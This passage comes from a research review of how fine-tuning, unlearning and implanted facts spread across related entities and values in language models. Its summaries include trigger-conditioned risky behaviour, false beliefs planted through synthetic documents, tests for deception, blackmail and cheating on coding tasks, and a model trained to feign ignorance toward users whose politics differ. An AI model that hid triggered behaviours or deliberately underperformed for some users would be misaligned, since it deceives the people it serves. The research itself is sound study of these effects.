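Here h is an entity's vector and C is the covariance matrix of all the entities' vectors. Whitening with C gives less weight to directions in which entities vary a lot. Li and colleagues call two entities superposed if the cosine between their whitened vectors is at least 0.9 in any layer.

The researchers tested two language models, two unlearning methods and three sets of entities: general, medical and social. Another model scored answers about each entity from 0 to 1. On average, unlearning lowered the scores of the removed entities by 0.29, those of other entities superposed with them by 0.33, and those of unrelated entities by 0.08. When the researchers instead removed the same number of random entities, the scores of the same superposed entities fell by only 0.05.

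Entities that share directions therefore tend to change together. The untouched entities may have lost slightly more than the removed ones because each untouched entity could overlap with several removed ones, so the effects added up.

Many of these pairs were not obviously related. Their names shared very little spelling, and their meanings were only moderately similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.66 when measured with a separate text model. A trainer who checked only the target's category would miss much of this damage.

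The measure should be interpreted with some caution. In a sample of 30 superposed pairs, the average cosine was 0.9996 for the bare names but 0.26 when the names appeared in questions, compared with 0.13 for unrelated pairs. The random comparison matched the number of entities removed, but not how thoroughly they were removed.

### Which forgotten facts come back

Entanglement may also affect how well the target itself can be removed. Shah, Hu and Le (2026), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, tried to remove knowledge of Harry Potter and a group of US senators from four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. They scored each prompt for entanglement by adding up the entities it named, counting each one 15% less for every step between it and the central figures. The steps come from a graph linking entities that appear together in the source text, so the score does not measure anything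 inside the model.

| Stage | Correlation between entanglement and correct recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After training on generic answers | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing retained text | −0.25 to −0.14 |

Shah and colleagues think that generic answers only hide the knowledge and leave the routes to it intact. They think gradient ascent damages the weights that well-connected facts share, and that each related example damages them again. This explanation fits the gradient account.

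They also rewrote prompts to name more or fewer entities while asking the same thing. Naming more entities raised recall from 11% to 69% after training on generic answers, but lowered it from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. A prompt that names more entities also gives the model more clues, which weakens this as evidence about storage. Before the rewriting, the gradient-ascent models recalled 37% of the facts in the high-scoring prompts and 13% in the low-scoring ones, the opposite of what the negative correlation would suggest.

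### Damage to siblings compared with spread

Adding knowledge gives clearer evidence of what has spread than removing it does. Fine-tuning GPT-J on one false fact about a physicist made it favor the same wrong field for other physicists, which shows that the new answer had spread to them. If a model gets a date wrong for Columbia after its knowledge of Challenger is removed, the error doesn't show what spread. It is evidence that knowledge of the two shuttles shares storage, but the model need not have learned anything like "forget space shuttles".

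In these experiments, the loss of knowledge often followed sentence structure or overlap in the model's internal representations, and some of it reached unrelated topics. If the removal had applied to the whole category, the loss should have covered the category fairly evenly and stopped near its boundary.

Unlearning can also leave much of the knowledge about its target entity in place. After Peleg and colleagues used RMU on the Challenger disaster, direct questions recovered only 4% of the facts. Adding indirect questions raised this to 80%, and reversed questions, such as which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, recovered 100%. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) cites earlier evidence that many methods act on the listed examples more than on the entity. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) reports that removing one training image usually leaves information from similar images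 recoverable. Like the over-ripple errors in knowledge editing, these removals can affect knowledge beyond the target while leaving some knowledge of the target intact.

*Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that entities introduced by fine-tuning are more vulnerable to unlearning than those learned in pretraining. A benchmark that first teaches a model about invented people may therefore be a poor guide to removing knowledge of real people.

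Training a model to refuse would test more directly whether a behavior spreads to the entity's category. A trainer could teach the model to decline questions about Challenger, with no retain set, then ask it about Columbia, other spacecraft and ships, counting refusals separately from wrong answers. Refusals about Columbia would show that the trained behavior had spread, while wrong answers could reflect only damage to the model.

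## Experiments that teach new facts about one entity

Researchers can also teach a model a new fact about an entity by training it on text, which is closer to ordinary fine-tuning than knowledge editing is. The fact may attach too narrowly, so the model uses it only when a prompt resembles the training text, or too broadly, so the model gives the same answer about other entities.

### Linking a name to a description

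In 2023, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot, stating, for example, that a chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) recount in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that the model answered in German when prompted as Pangolin. It had learned a behavior from a description and linked that behavior to a name. Berglund and colleagues introduced the term *out-of-context reasoning* for this ability, which Huang and colleagues later studied with invented people and their languages.

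Later work left out the description. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues trained models on the distances and directions between other cities and one identified only by a codename, such as "City 12345". The models could then identify the city and answer questions about it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to pick the riskier of two options, and the models described themselves as risky, although the training examples contained no such description.

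### How far an implanted fact reaches

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Synthetic documents and a persuasive system prompt each made the model apply most of the facts in practical tasks, questions about their consequences and rough estimates. The gravity claim, for example, affected the model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit did poorly, as it did on indirect questions in RippleEdits.

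The researchers then told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. This weakened the effect of the system prompt substantially but the effect of the documents only slightly.

They also varied the documents to find out which features mattered.

| Change to the documents | Effect on how well the model adopted the fact |
|---|---|
| Fewer contradictions of the invented world | Much better |
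| Clearer and more direct statements of the fact | Much better |
| More realistic appearance | Little change |
| Real, invented or no named institutions | No difference |
| Everyday language in place of technical terms | Somewhat worse on some tests |
| More varied documents, with the total fixed at 40,000 | Little change on direct questions, much better on indirect ones |
| A notice that the document is false | Worse only for the most implausible facts |

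The variety of the training texts mattered most for how widely the model applied a fact. At the lowest level of variety, all 40,000 texts were paraphrases of a single description, and the model could answer direct questions about the fact but used it less when reasoning about related matters. The gradient account may explain this. Training on a recipe, a safety manual and an equipment catalog probably changes weights that the model uses to answer different later questions, while training on paraphrases of one description mostly changes weights used for the same few questions.

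All of these tests measure how far the training spreads across facts about one subject. To find out whether the model applies the false baking temperature of 450°F only to cakes, the researchers would also need to ask it about bread and biscuits.

### How one surprising text leaks into other answers

*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (Sun, Aksitov and colleagues, 2025) tests for this kind of leakage. Its dataset, Outlandish, has 1,320 short texts written by a language model, 110 for each of 12 keywords. The keywords are colors, places, jobs and foods. The texts range from true statements to randomly shuffled words. One text about hurricanes ends with the claim that vermilion is the color most often associated with joy.

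For each text, they ran a separate experiment, putting it into 20 to 40 consecutive training batches alongside seven ordinary examples. They then gave the model unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of polluted water is", and calculated a *priming score*:

priming = average over test prompts of (keyword's probability after training ÷ its probability before)

After training on the text about joy, the model also used "vermilion" for sand, polluted water and human skin. The word became more likely in prompts about countries or jobs too, but by much less. The leak therefore depended on the kind of answer a prompt called for, since sand and polluted water have little in common with joy except that a prompt can ask what color they are.

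The best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in the training text before learning it. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and very little when it was higher. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. It also held among texts with the same keyword, which share the same test prompts and starting probabilities, so it can't simply be due to some words being rarer than others. In one version of the experiment, the text appeared only once every 20 batches, and three appearances were enough to produce the pattern.

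The gradient account predicts part of this, because a surprising word leaves a larger error and so causes a larger weight change. The priming score corresponds to the numerator of a spillover ratio, so it may be high only because the model had more to learn from a text. If that were the whole explanation, priming should increase as the model memorizes the text. During the first five training steps, priming and memorization increased together in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma. Sun and colleagues say they do not yet understand the mechanism.

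They found two ways to reduce priming. One is to rewrite the text so that intermediate ideas lead up to the surprising word. On the 48 texts that had caused the most priming, this lowered the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama. Part of that drop may have happened anyway, because scores chosen for being extreme tend to fall when measured again, but the method also reduced priming more than simple rewording or adding the text's logical consequences did.

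The other method discards the largest 8% of the weight changes. It reduced priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96%, while the model still remembered most of what it had learned. Keeping only the largest 15% of changes preserved both the memory and the priming. The smaller changes were therefore enough to store the text without most of the leakage, which is good evidence that learning a fact doesn't have to cause leakage.

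### When a model relies on the question instead of the name

In the vermilion example, the model seems to have learned more about questions about color than about joy. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) describes how training can cause a similar failure even when every training example is true.

Suppose a trainer fine-tunes a model on the question "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?", with the answer "Actor". If the model knows little about Wallock, the word "occupation" may predict the answer better than his name does. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with one attention layer, training then shifts attention from the name to the question:

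change in attention to the name ∝ (a − f) · Vs − (a − f) · Vp

Here a is the correct answer, f is the model's current prediction, s is the name and p is the question word. The matrix V retrieves what the model has stored under each of them. When the model has stored little about the name, the first term is small and the result can be negative. Because every question about occupations contains the same question word, the model then attends less to all names in such questions, including those it has stored a lot about.

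To test this in Llama-7B, they used questions whose answers were always "USA", "Soccer" or "Actor". They trained one copy of the model on the more popular half of the entities and another on the less popular half. The test questions had other answers, so a model that defaulted to these three would be wrong. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on popular entities and 37.4% after training on obscure ones. The model trained on obscure entities also paid less attention to the names in the test questions, as the theory predicts.

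Both models still beat the original, which scored 20.1% when prompted with the questions, so training on obscure entities did not completely stop the model from using names. The gap between the two trained models was negligible for the most popular fifth of the test questions and widened as less popular ones were included. On ordinary question sets, training on a random half of the data worked almost as well as training on the popular half, so a few well-known entities may be enough to keep the model's attention on names.

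Kaplan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Teaching a model about places named with random codes did almost no damage to its knowledge of real cities. However, their facts covered many countries, so no single answer would have fit them all.

Tarrow is closer to the Wallock case. The model has no prior information about the brand, and all 500 training questions have hostile answers, so the wording "Is a ... any good?" predicts hostility just as well as the name does. A trainer could test how much familiarity matters by repeating the experiment with a famous brand and comparing how far the hostility spreads to Osterby in each case.

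### One vector for every input

What LoRA adapters add to a model's internal activity is another reason to expect broad spread. Wang and colleagues repeated the codename and risky-choice experiments described above on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They trained an adapter on a single layer and recorded the vectors it added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. On the tasks without a trigger, nearly all these vectors lay along the same line.

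This suggests that the adapter works much like a *steering vector*, a fixed direction added to a model's activations that shifts its behavior. To test this, the researchers trained a single vector in place of the adapter. On these tasks, the vector matched or beat the adapter at getting the model to state what it had learned. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents concepts such as risk or a particular city, and that training finds a direction toward them.

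The adapters' effects may not have been strictly constant. The researchers ignored the sign when they compared directions, and cosines ignore length, so an adapter could still have a strong effect at one name and almost none at another. For the codenamed cities and functions, they also added the trained vector only at the codename's tokens, so they supplied the link to the entity themselves. The risk experiment needed no such link because the behavior was supposed to apply to every choice.

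A vector v added to every input is the same whether or not the prompt mentions Tarrow. If the rest of the model were linear, v would change the score for a negative answer by the same amount in every prompt, and the spillover ratio would be 1 for coffee makers, toasters and birthday parties. Any selectivity therefore has to come from how later layers respond to v.

Attention layers can respond selectively. Each token sends out a *query*, which the layer compares with the *keys* of earlier tokens to decide how much attention each one gets. If h is the vector at the current token, Q is the matrix that produces queries and k is an earlier token's key, then adding v changes the score from Qh · k to

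Q(h + v) · k = Qh · k + Qv · k

The last term depends on the key, so the same v can increase attention to one word but not to others. Suppose ten tokens each get 10% of the attention, and v adds 3 to the score for "Tarrow" and 0 to the others. The share of attention on "Tarrow" then rises to 69%. If "Osterby" is in its place and v adds 1.8 because the two keys are similar, the share on "Osterby" rises to 40%. This increase is about half the increase for "Tarrow". If the prompt contains neither brand, v doesn't change the attention.

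Wang and colleagues found preliminary evidence of this mechanism when they trained a model to choose risky options only if a trigger was present. They added the same vector at the last token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, and the model still behaved almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind. When they restored the original queries at that token, the trigger stopped working. A constant vector can therefore produce selective behavior, but how selective it is depends on distinctions the model could already make.

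The vector can also be specific to one domain. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, trained models to make risky choices or write insecure code, then asked them to describe their own behavior. A single vector was enough to produce accurate descriptions in 76% to 100% of answers. When they applied a vector from one domain to the other, the rate was only 10% to 22%.

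Bozoukov and colleagues also report that the vectors for the two domains point in nearly unrelated directions. This is weaker evidence that the model represents the domains separately, because Wang and colleagues found low similarity even between vectors trained for the same function with different random seeds.

### Traces on unrelated text

If fine-tuning adds much the same vector everywhere, that vector should be detectable even on text unrelated to the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested this in 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts from synthetic documents. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. When they translated these differences into words, 20% to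 80% of the top 20 words were about the subject of the fine-tuning.

They gave this information to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained on. With five test prompts per model, the agent identified at least the broad subject or purpose for 91% of the models, but gave detailed and accurate descriptions for only 30%. An agent without the information identified the broad subject or purpose for 39%, even with 50 prompts. For one model trained on the false baking facts, the top words included "culinary" and "masterful". This trace was mostly about the topic, and less about the particular claim.

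Minder and colleagues suggest that the traces are a form of overfitting. Every training document is about the same subject, so the model can reduce its loss by always leaning toward that subject. They tested this by removing the trace from the activity of three models. The models got worse at predicting the training documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary web text. The third, Gemma, had changed so much during fine-tuning that replacing its activity in almost any direction did some harm.

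When ordinary web text is mixed into the training data, training penalizes this constant lean. One web text for every ten synthetic documents reduced the traces considerably. With two web texts for every synthetic document, adding the remaining difference to the model's activity hardly made its output more like the training data. The smallest Llama model lost its traces at the lowest ratio, but it also learned the false facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no trace, so results from models fine-tuned on one narrow subject may overstate the traces that ordinary training leaves.

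Training a model on claims about one entity can also make it mention that entity more often. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, and it then brought up the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Even when they added web pages to the training data and put a tag in front of each document, their models still mentioned the implanted subjects somewhat more often than the original model did. The effect spread to new contexts, but the model was still talking about Relyvrio.

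Kaplan and colleagues measured how far a model's internal vectors for entities outside the training data moved while it learned about invented places. The cosine distance reached about 0.05 during the first pass through the data, whether the places had realistic names or random codes. It then stayed there for the codes but rose to 0.11 for the realistic names. This separates a general shift from the extra movement caused by overlapping names. Training on the codes did almost no damage to old facts, so the general shift seems to have been fairly harmless, and most of the harm seems to have come with the extra movement.

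### Adding new cities to a map

A model can also fail to treat a new entity like the rest of its category. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, studied this with a small model that had learned seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as calculating the distance between two of them. The model never saw the cities' coordinates, but it formed an internal map from which the coordinates could be read. Park then invented Atlantis, a set of 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean, and fine-tuned the model on one task involving them. The fine-tuning data also included some of the original data and a few examples to prompt the other tasks.

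If the model treated the new places like any other cities, it should be able to use them in every task it could do with cities. Whether it could depended on the training task. After training on angles, the model could use Atlantis much better in all the other tasks, but after training on distances, it could use Atlantis only for distances. Distances from a few known cities are enough to locate a place on a map, so missing information doesn't explain the difference.

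Distance training also did harm when combined with other tasks. Park fine-tuned the model on all 21 pairs of tasks, expecting each pair to do as well as the better of its two tasks alone, but pairs that included distance did worse. He then trained a simple linear formula to read the coordinates of ordinary cities from the model's internal activity. When he applied it to Atlantis, the errors were nearly ten times as large for pairs that included distance as for pairs that did not. Atlantis's position in the ocean did not cause these errors, because a model trained on Atlantis from the start placed it as accurately as any other city.

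Park's explanation is that distance training stores the new cities in a part of the model's activity that the other tasks do not use. Models trained from scratch on distances alone also had the least typical internal maps, and similarity between tasks' maps partly predicted which tasks would transfer, though Park notes that this evidence is only correlational. Still, the experiment points to a possibility that the simplest version of the overlap theory leaves out. A model may use one shared map to answer questions, while the gradients from a particular task bypass that map. Measuring how similar Tarrow and Osterby look inside a model might therefore lead to the wrong prediction for some kinds of training.

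Yang and Park provide causal evidence about the map. When they fed each city's true coordinates into the model's internal activity throughout training, accuracy on their angle problems that mix the Americas with the rest of the world rose from 17% to 90%. With shuffled coordinates, it stayed at 17%.

They also trained two poorly generalizing models to copy the internal activity of a good one, which raised their accuracy to 27% and 28%. Copying the good model's outputs left accuracy at about 7%, although it made the models' predictions more alike.

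In another version, no pretraining statement linked a city in the Americas with one elsewhere. Fine-tuning on the missing links did not join the two maps, and accuracy on the mixed problems stayed at 11%. Copying the internal activity of a model with a joint map did raise accuracy. Copying also raised accuracy on unfamiliar two-step questions from 26% to 40% in Pythia, a small language model trained on ordinary text.

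## Experiments that train preferences about particular things

A model that learns to prefer cream cheese to Brie might have learned to favor mild cheeses, cheap food or American products. These categories overlap instead of nesting like Dalmatian, dog and animal, so no single series of increasingly broad categories can test how far the preference has spread. Researchers usually pick one or two likely categories in advance and test those.

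In *Story Imprinting* (2026), GPT-4.1 learned to like or dislike working on spreadsheets. It chose spreadsheets over giving emotional support 67% of the time after learning to like them and 19% of the time after learning to dislike them. The same effect appeared when it chose between other analytical tasks and more emotional ones, so the preference had spread to similar tasks. The original model chose spreadsheets 24% of the time, but training on neutral data also made it choose them substantially less often. Comparing the two trained models is therefore safer than comparing either one with the original.

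### One set of cheese preferences and two explanations

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same preferences could lead a model to adopt different values. A model spec is a developer's document describing how its model should behave. The method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on synthetic documents about the spec.

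Researchers wrote two specs for Llama 3.1 8B. Both gave it the same tastes in cheese, but one explained them by a preference for affordable, accessible things and the other by support for America. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.

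They then tested the models on subjects unrelated to cheese. The affordability model consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion. The America model agreed more with pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents and general chat data, but not on the cheese chats, showed the values less strongly than models trained on both the documents and the cheese chats. The results are averages over four training runs.

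The documents did much more than mention cheese and America together. The pro-America part of the *Model Spec Midtraining* dataset contains 6,400 surveys, reviews, reports and other texts about Llama's tastes. Of these, 1,400 fall under "Core Nationalistic Philosophy", including one that discusses national loyalty as a virtue. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents had to present the behavior as a consequence of the value, since it was not enough for the two to appear together in the training data.

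Both models trained on the same cheese chats, so the difference in their values must come from the documents. On the Bayesian account, the documents changed the prior, and the chats were consistent with both explanations. But the difference does not establish that the cheese preferences themselves attached to affordability in one model and to America in the other. To show that, the chats would have to strengthen the value more in a model trained on the documents than in one that was not, so the test also needs models trained on the chats alone.

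### The same experiment on six models

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, included those models when they repeated the experiment, as closely as the published materials allowed, on six language models. They trained each one on the affordability documents, the America documents or neither, and then with or without the cheese chats. They measured the extra effect of combining the two stages:

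interaction = (both − documents only) − (cheese chats only − neither)

Suppose 50% of a model's answers favor America with neither stage, 53% with only the chats, 60% with only the documents, and 70% with both. The chats add 10 percentage points after the documents but 3 without them, so the interaction is 7 points. If the chats had added 10 points in both cases, the interaction would be zero, although the model with both stages would still have the highest score.

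| Model | Interaction for affordability | Interaction for America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | 0.160 |
| Gemma | 0.115 | 0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | 0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | 0.020 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.199 | 0.010 |
| Granite | 0.084 | 0.062 |

These figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero for affordability in Llama, OLMo and Qwen, and for America in Qwen and Nemo. Gemma's figure for America is marginally significant. Granite is the only model with a clear interaction for both values.

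The America documents had a strong effect without any cheese chats, and in OLMo, Qwen and Nemo they produced more pro-America answers alone than with the chats. This makes OLMo's positive interaction of 0.092 less impressive. The chats lowered OLMo's pro-America score after the documents, so for the interaction to be positive, they must have lowered it by more than 0.092 in the model without the documents. The documents made this drop smaller, which is different from the cheese preferences spreading to patriotism.

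Baines and colleagues ran each condition once, so some of the variation between models may be noise. Together, the two studies are good evidence that documents can determine which broad value a model shows after identical fine-tuning. The evidence that the cheese preferences carry that value further is much weaker and varies by model.

### How later training can weaken the effect

Baines and colleagues also tested what happens when some of the fine-tuning examples contradict the documents. In an invented world of trading ships, a model had to assign crews either by a charter that ignores cost or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a large model, GLM-4.5-Air, on documents about one of these rules, then on 8,192 examples in which both rules gave the same answer. In later cases where the rules disagreed, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time,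 and the model trained on the other documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

They then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that fit only the other rule. The rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the rate of choosing the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%. These examples work like contrast examples, and a strict Bayesian learner would also switch rules. But the model trained on the charter documents still endorsed the charter in ordinary chat about as often as before, so a survey of its opinions would not have shown the change.

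OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested a related kind of training on a larger scale in March 2026. One copy of a model trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, another trained on 230,000 about AI systems that behave badly, and a third trained on neither set. All three then went through reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems before answering.

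On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the models still differed in the expected order, though the gaps were small. On most chat tests, the first two models scored about the same, and both matched or beat the third. Average scores on tests with tools and longer tasks did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may have made the subject of AI behavior more prominent, which could explain why even the bad examples sometimes helped.

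| | Cheese experiment | OpenAI's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | About the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model |
| Documents | Explain the assistant's own tastes by a value | Describe fictional AI systems making good or bad choices |
| Training afterward | General chat and cheese preferences | Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on math, code and reasoning questions |
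| Tests | Tastes and political opinions in new areas | Deception, blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and similar behavior |

The most important difference is in the training that followed the documents. The cheese chats demonstrated a preference that the documents had explained, whereas OpenAI's math and coding problems did not demonstrate the kind of good or bad behavior described in its documents. OpenAI's experiment is therefore closer to the documents-only condition followed by much heavier training. Its result is evidence that the effect of documents can fade, but it does not contradict the finding that documents can guide how a model generalizes from later examples.

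Reinforcement learning itself may also matter. In another version of the ship experiment, which Baines and colleagues ran on Gemma 4, the charter documents raised the rate of following the charter by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same task without written reasoning.

### Favorite sports teams and political answers

Terry (2026) tested what a model does with bare preferences that hint at a wider identity, which none of the cheese studies shows. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B on a single question, "What's your favorite sports team?" One copy was trained on 99 answers naming teams from the American South, and the other on 98 naming teams from coastal states. Terry predicted that the Southern model would become more conservative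 and the coastal model more liberal.

Both fine-tuned models then rated their support for nine political positions, parties and institutions from 0 to 9, on questions Terry had registered in advance. The original model put at least 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. The fine-tuned models spread their probability more widely, sometimes around a different number. Both often gave 0 for the immigration agency ICE, where the original gave 5, and both occasionally gave 1 for gay marriage, where the original almost always gave 9.

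But the two models' answers were similar and showed no clear political direction. Both supported gun rights and abortion more than the original model did. Because the coastal model also shifted toward gun rights, the Southern model's shift is unlikely to be a conservative identity spreading from football to politics. It could have looked that way if Terry had trained only the Southern model.

Terry offers two simpler explanations. The original model tends to deny having opinions, so any training on favorites may teach it to express some. Fine-tuning may also have made the models less coherent. For instance, after giving gay marriage a 1, the Southern model sometimes explained that marriage equality is a basic human right. Training a third copy on favorite colors would help separate these effects from anything specific to sports.

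The test also skipped the categories between teams and national politics. Questions about Southern food, music or cities might have revealed a regional preference that had no political consequences.

### Fruit preferences and political opponents

Another experiment examined how a model treats users who share its tastes. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on examples that gave the model a favorite fruit and included a user who liked or disliked it. In the first version, the model learned to agree with users who shared its taste and disagree with the others. It learned this well for fruit, but when the researchers asked philosophy questions and replaced the fruits with film genres, it behaved much like the original model in three training runs.

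Both the subject of the questions and the kind of preference had changed, so either change could explain the failure. Another model was trained on data in which three-quarters of the examples showed disagreement. It did not learn the distinction even for fruit. Instead, the imbalance in the data made it less agreeable overall. On the philosophy test, agreement fell from 83.5% to 69% with users who shared its tastes, and from 72% to 67% with those who did not.

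In the second version, the model learned to help users who shared its taste in fruit and give vague or unhelpful answers to those who did not. This behavior did extend to politics in some cases. When the prompt made the model a supporter of the Democratic Party and the user a Republican, the model claimed not to know the smallest prime number ending in 5. The effect did not appear when the prompt only hinted at the user's politics. The researchers judged these results by reading examples and did not measure how often the behavior occurred, so the evidence that it extends to politics is weak.

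The trained behavior here was a response to a mismatch between two preferences, whatever they were about. The training examples covered many fruits, so attaching the behavior to any one fruit would not have worked. But all the preferences in training were about fruit, and the model seems to have recognized the same kind of conflict in politics only when the prompt stated it plainly.

### Economics, workplace advice and food safety

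In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) found much more orderly spread when the training answers contained arguments and advice. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, academic answers that leaned left, leaned right or were balanced. They also used smaller sets of practical business questions and workplace advice.

Graham and colleagues wrote 500 test prompts. Ten categories of prompts were ideological, such as criminal justice and the environment, and eight concerned everyday choices, such as vacations and food. A control group included questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. Another language model scored the political lean of each answer. The table gives the average shift across the ideological categories, with positive numbers for shifts to the left.

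| Training data | Number of examples | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.17 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.19 |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | +0.13 |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | −0.14 |
| Workplace advice that stresses systemic causes | 50 | +0.15 |

After economics training, the model's answers in the everyday categories also shifted, though mostly by less. Its answers to the control questions barely changed, so it had not simply become more opinionated about everything. Training on balanced answers also moved the model somewhat to the right, so the difference between the left and right versions measures the effect of ideology better than either version's distance from the original model.

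Some of the training's effects went well beyond political opinions. Models with right-leaning training preferred turning right at a fork and stirring clockwise, while those with left-leaning training preferred the opposite. Preferences between east and west showed no such shift. Grouping free-market economics with turning right makes little sense ideologically, but it is easy to explain if the model's representations of the two meanings of "right" overlap.

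The models also gave extreme answers that were not in the training data. Eight open questions asked what the model thought of a particular group of people. After training on right-leaning economics, 28% of the answers included extreme content, compared with none before.

The food-safety results are harder to interpret because answers to the control questions also changed. Graham and colleagues trained one model on false claims about food and another on accurate claims written in the style of a wellness magazine. On their scale for credulous or wellness-style answers, health questions shifted by 0.88 and 0.49, respectively, and control questions by 0.59 and 0.27. Since the control questions shifted more than half as much as the health questions in both models, some of the effect may be a general change in tone. The wellness style still had practical effects. On prompts involving dangerous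 delusions, the model's score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58, even though its training data were accurate.

They put five training examples in the original model's system prompt to find out how much of the political shift a prompt could produce. On new economics questions, this reproduced most of the effect of fine-tuning. On other subjects, it usually moved the answers in the same direction but by less, and the right-leaning examples often had little effect. Sometimes fine-tuning caused a substantial shift where the prompt caused none.

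Putting a few examples in a prompt is therefore an easy way to predict the likely direction of spread, but finding no spread this way does not rule it out after fine-tuning. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of changing the weights, because the fine-tuned model trained on as many as 200 examples, four times each, while the prompted model had only five in its prompt. Repeating the test with all the examples in the prompt would be fairer.

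Adding an equal amount of ordinary assistant data reduced the spread unevenly. The left-leaning model kept about half its average shift and still moved significantly in all ten ideological categories, while the right-leaning model moved significantly in only two. A smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, shifted in the expected directions but by less (+0.09 and −0.04).

### Conversations compared with documents

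The format of the training data may affect whether a preference changes what a model does as well as what it says. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* compares synthetic document fine-tuning with training on conversations that express political beliefs. After training on liberal or conservative conversations, models' answers shifted most on direct political questions and less on questions less related to politics, but the training also affected their behavior on a separate task that measured gender bias.

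The documents were about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis. They changed the models' attitudes on closely related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in practical tasks. The paper concludes that stated preferences generalize to actions more readily than beliefs implanted through documents do.

The format may not explain the whole difference, because the two kinds of data covered different subjects. Political identity is linked to many opinions in ordinary text, whereas a belief about the gig economy may have fewer obvious consequences for other tasks. Slocum and colleagues also found that models could apply facts learned from documents in practical tasks, but they tested each fact only on tasks about the same subject.

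A Google DeepMind experiment on Gemini 3 Flash avoids part of this problem by teaching the same good traits in both formats, using documents that described Gemini as having the traits and chats that demonstrated them. The documents were much better at teaching the model to name the traits when asked about important values. The chats changed its behavior more reliably, including in long conversations and tool-use tasks that were unlike the training data. Early models trained on the documents could often recall a trait that they did not show in conversation, much like the model that endorsed the charter while choosing the cheapest crew.

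Training on chats can also make a behavior spread too far. The team tried to teach good judgment about when to act using examples of asking for clarification, and the model began asking for clarification even on "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but too many called for the same response. The team suggests that a model trained mostly on cases where a behavior is appropriate may learn to do it all the time. Mixing in ordinary chat data helped with the more general problem of narrow training data.

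### Predicting where a preference will spread

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, measured how training on one value spreads to others, using 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. They trained four models on 49 of the values, one at a time, with two training methods, then tested each trained model on situations in which two values conflicted. Their score is the share of the gap to 100% that training closes. For example, a model that acts on a value 60% of the time before training and 80% afterward scores 0.5.

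They then tried to predict these scores from how similar the values were before training. Similarity between written descriptions of the values barely predicted the scores, with a correlation of 0.05. The best measures used the model's internal activity while it gave answers that supported or opposed each value, and their correlation reached 0.45. Comparing only the text of such answers also worked much better than comparing descriptions.

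This may be compatible with the finding that political shifts shrink with distance in meaning, although the two seem to conflict. That finding compares broad groups of questions, while Liu and colleagues had to rank thousands of pairs of values. Distance in meaning may be enough to distinguish politics from gardening, but not to predict whether training on honesty will affect patience more than courage.

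The gradient formula and any similarity measure are symmetric, but the real effects need not be. Liu and colleagues averaged the effects that each pair of values had on each other, and these averages had a correlation of 0.89 with the original scores. Averaging two unrelated sets of scores would give about 0.71, and 0.89 suggests a correlation of roughly 0.6 between the two directions. The gradient account's symmetry is therefore a useful approximation, but it misses a good deal.

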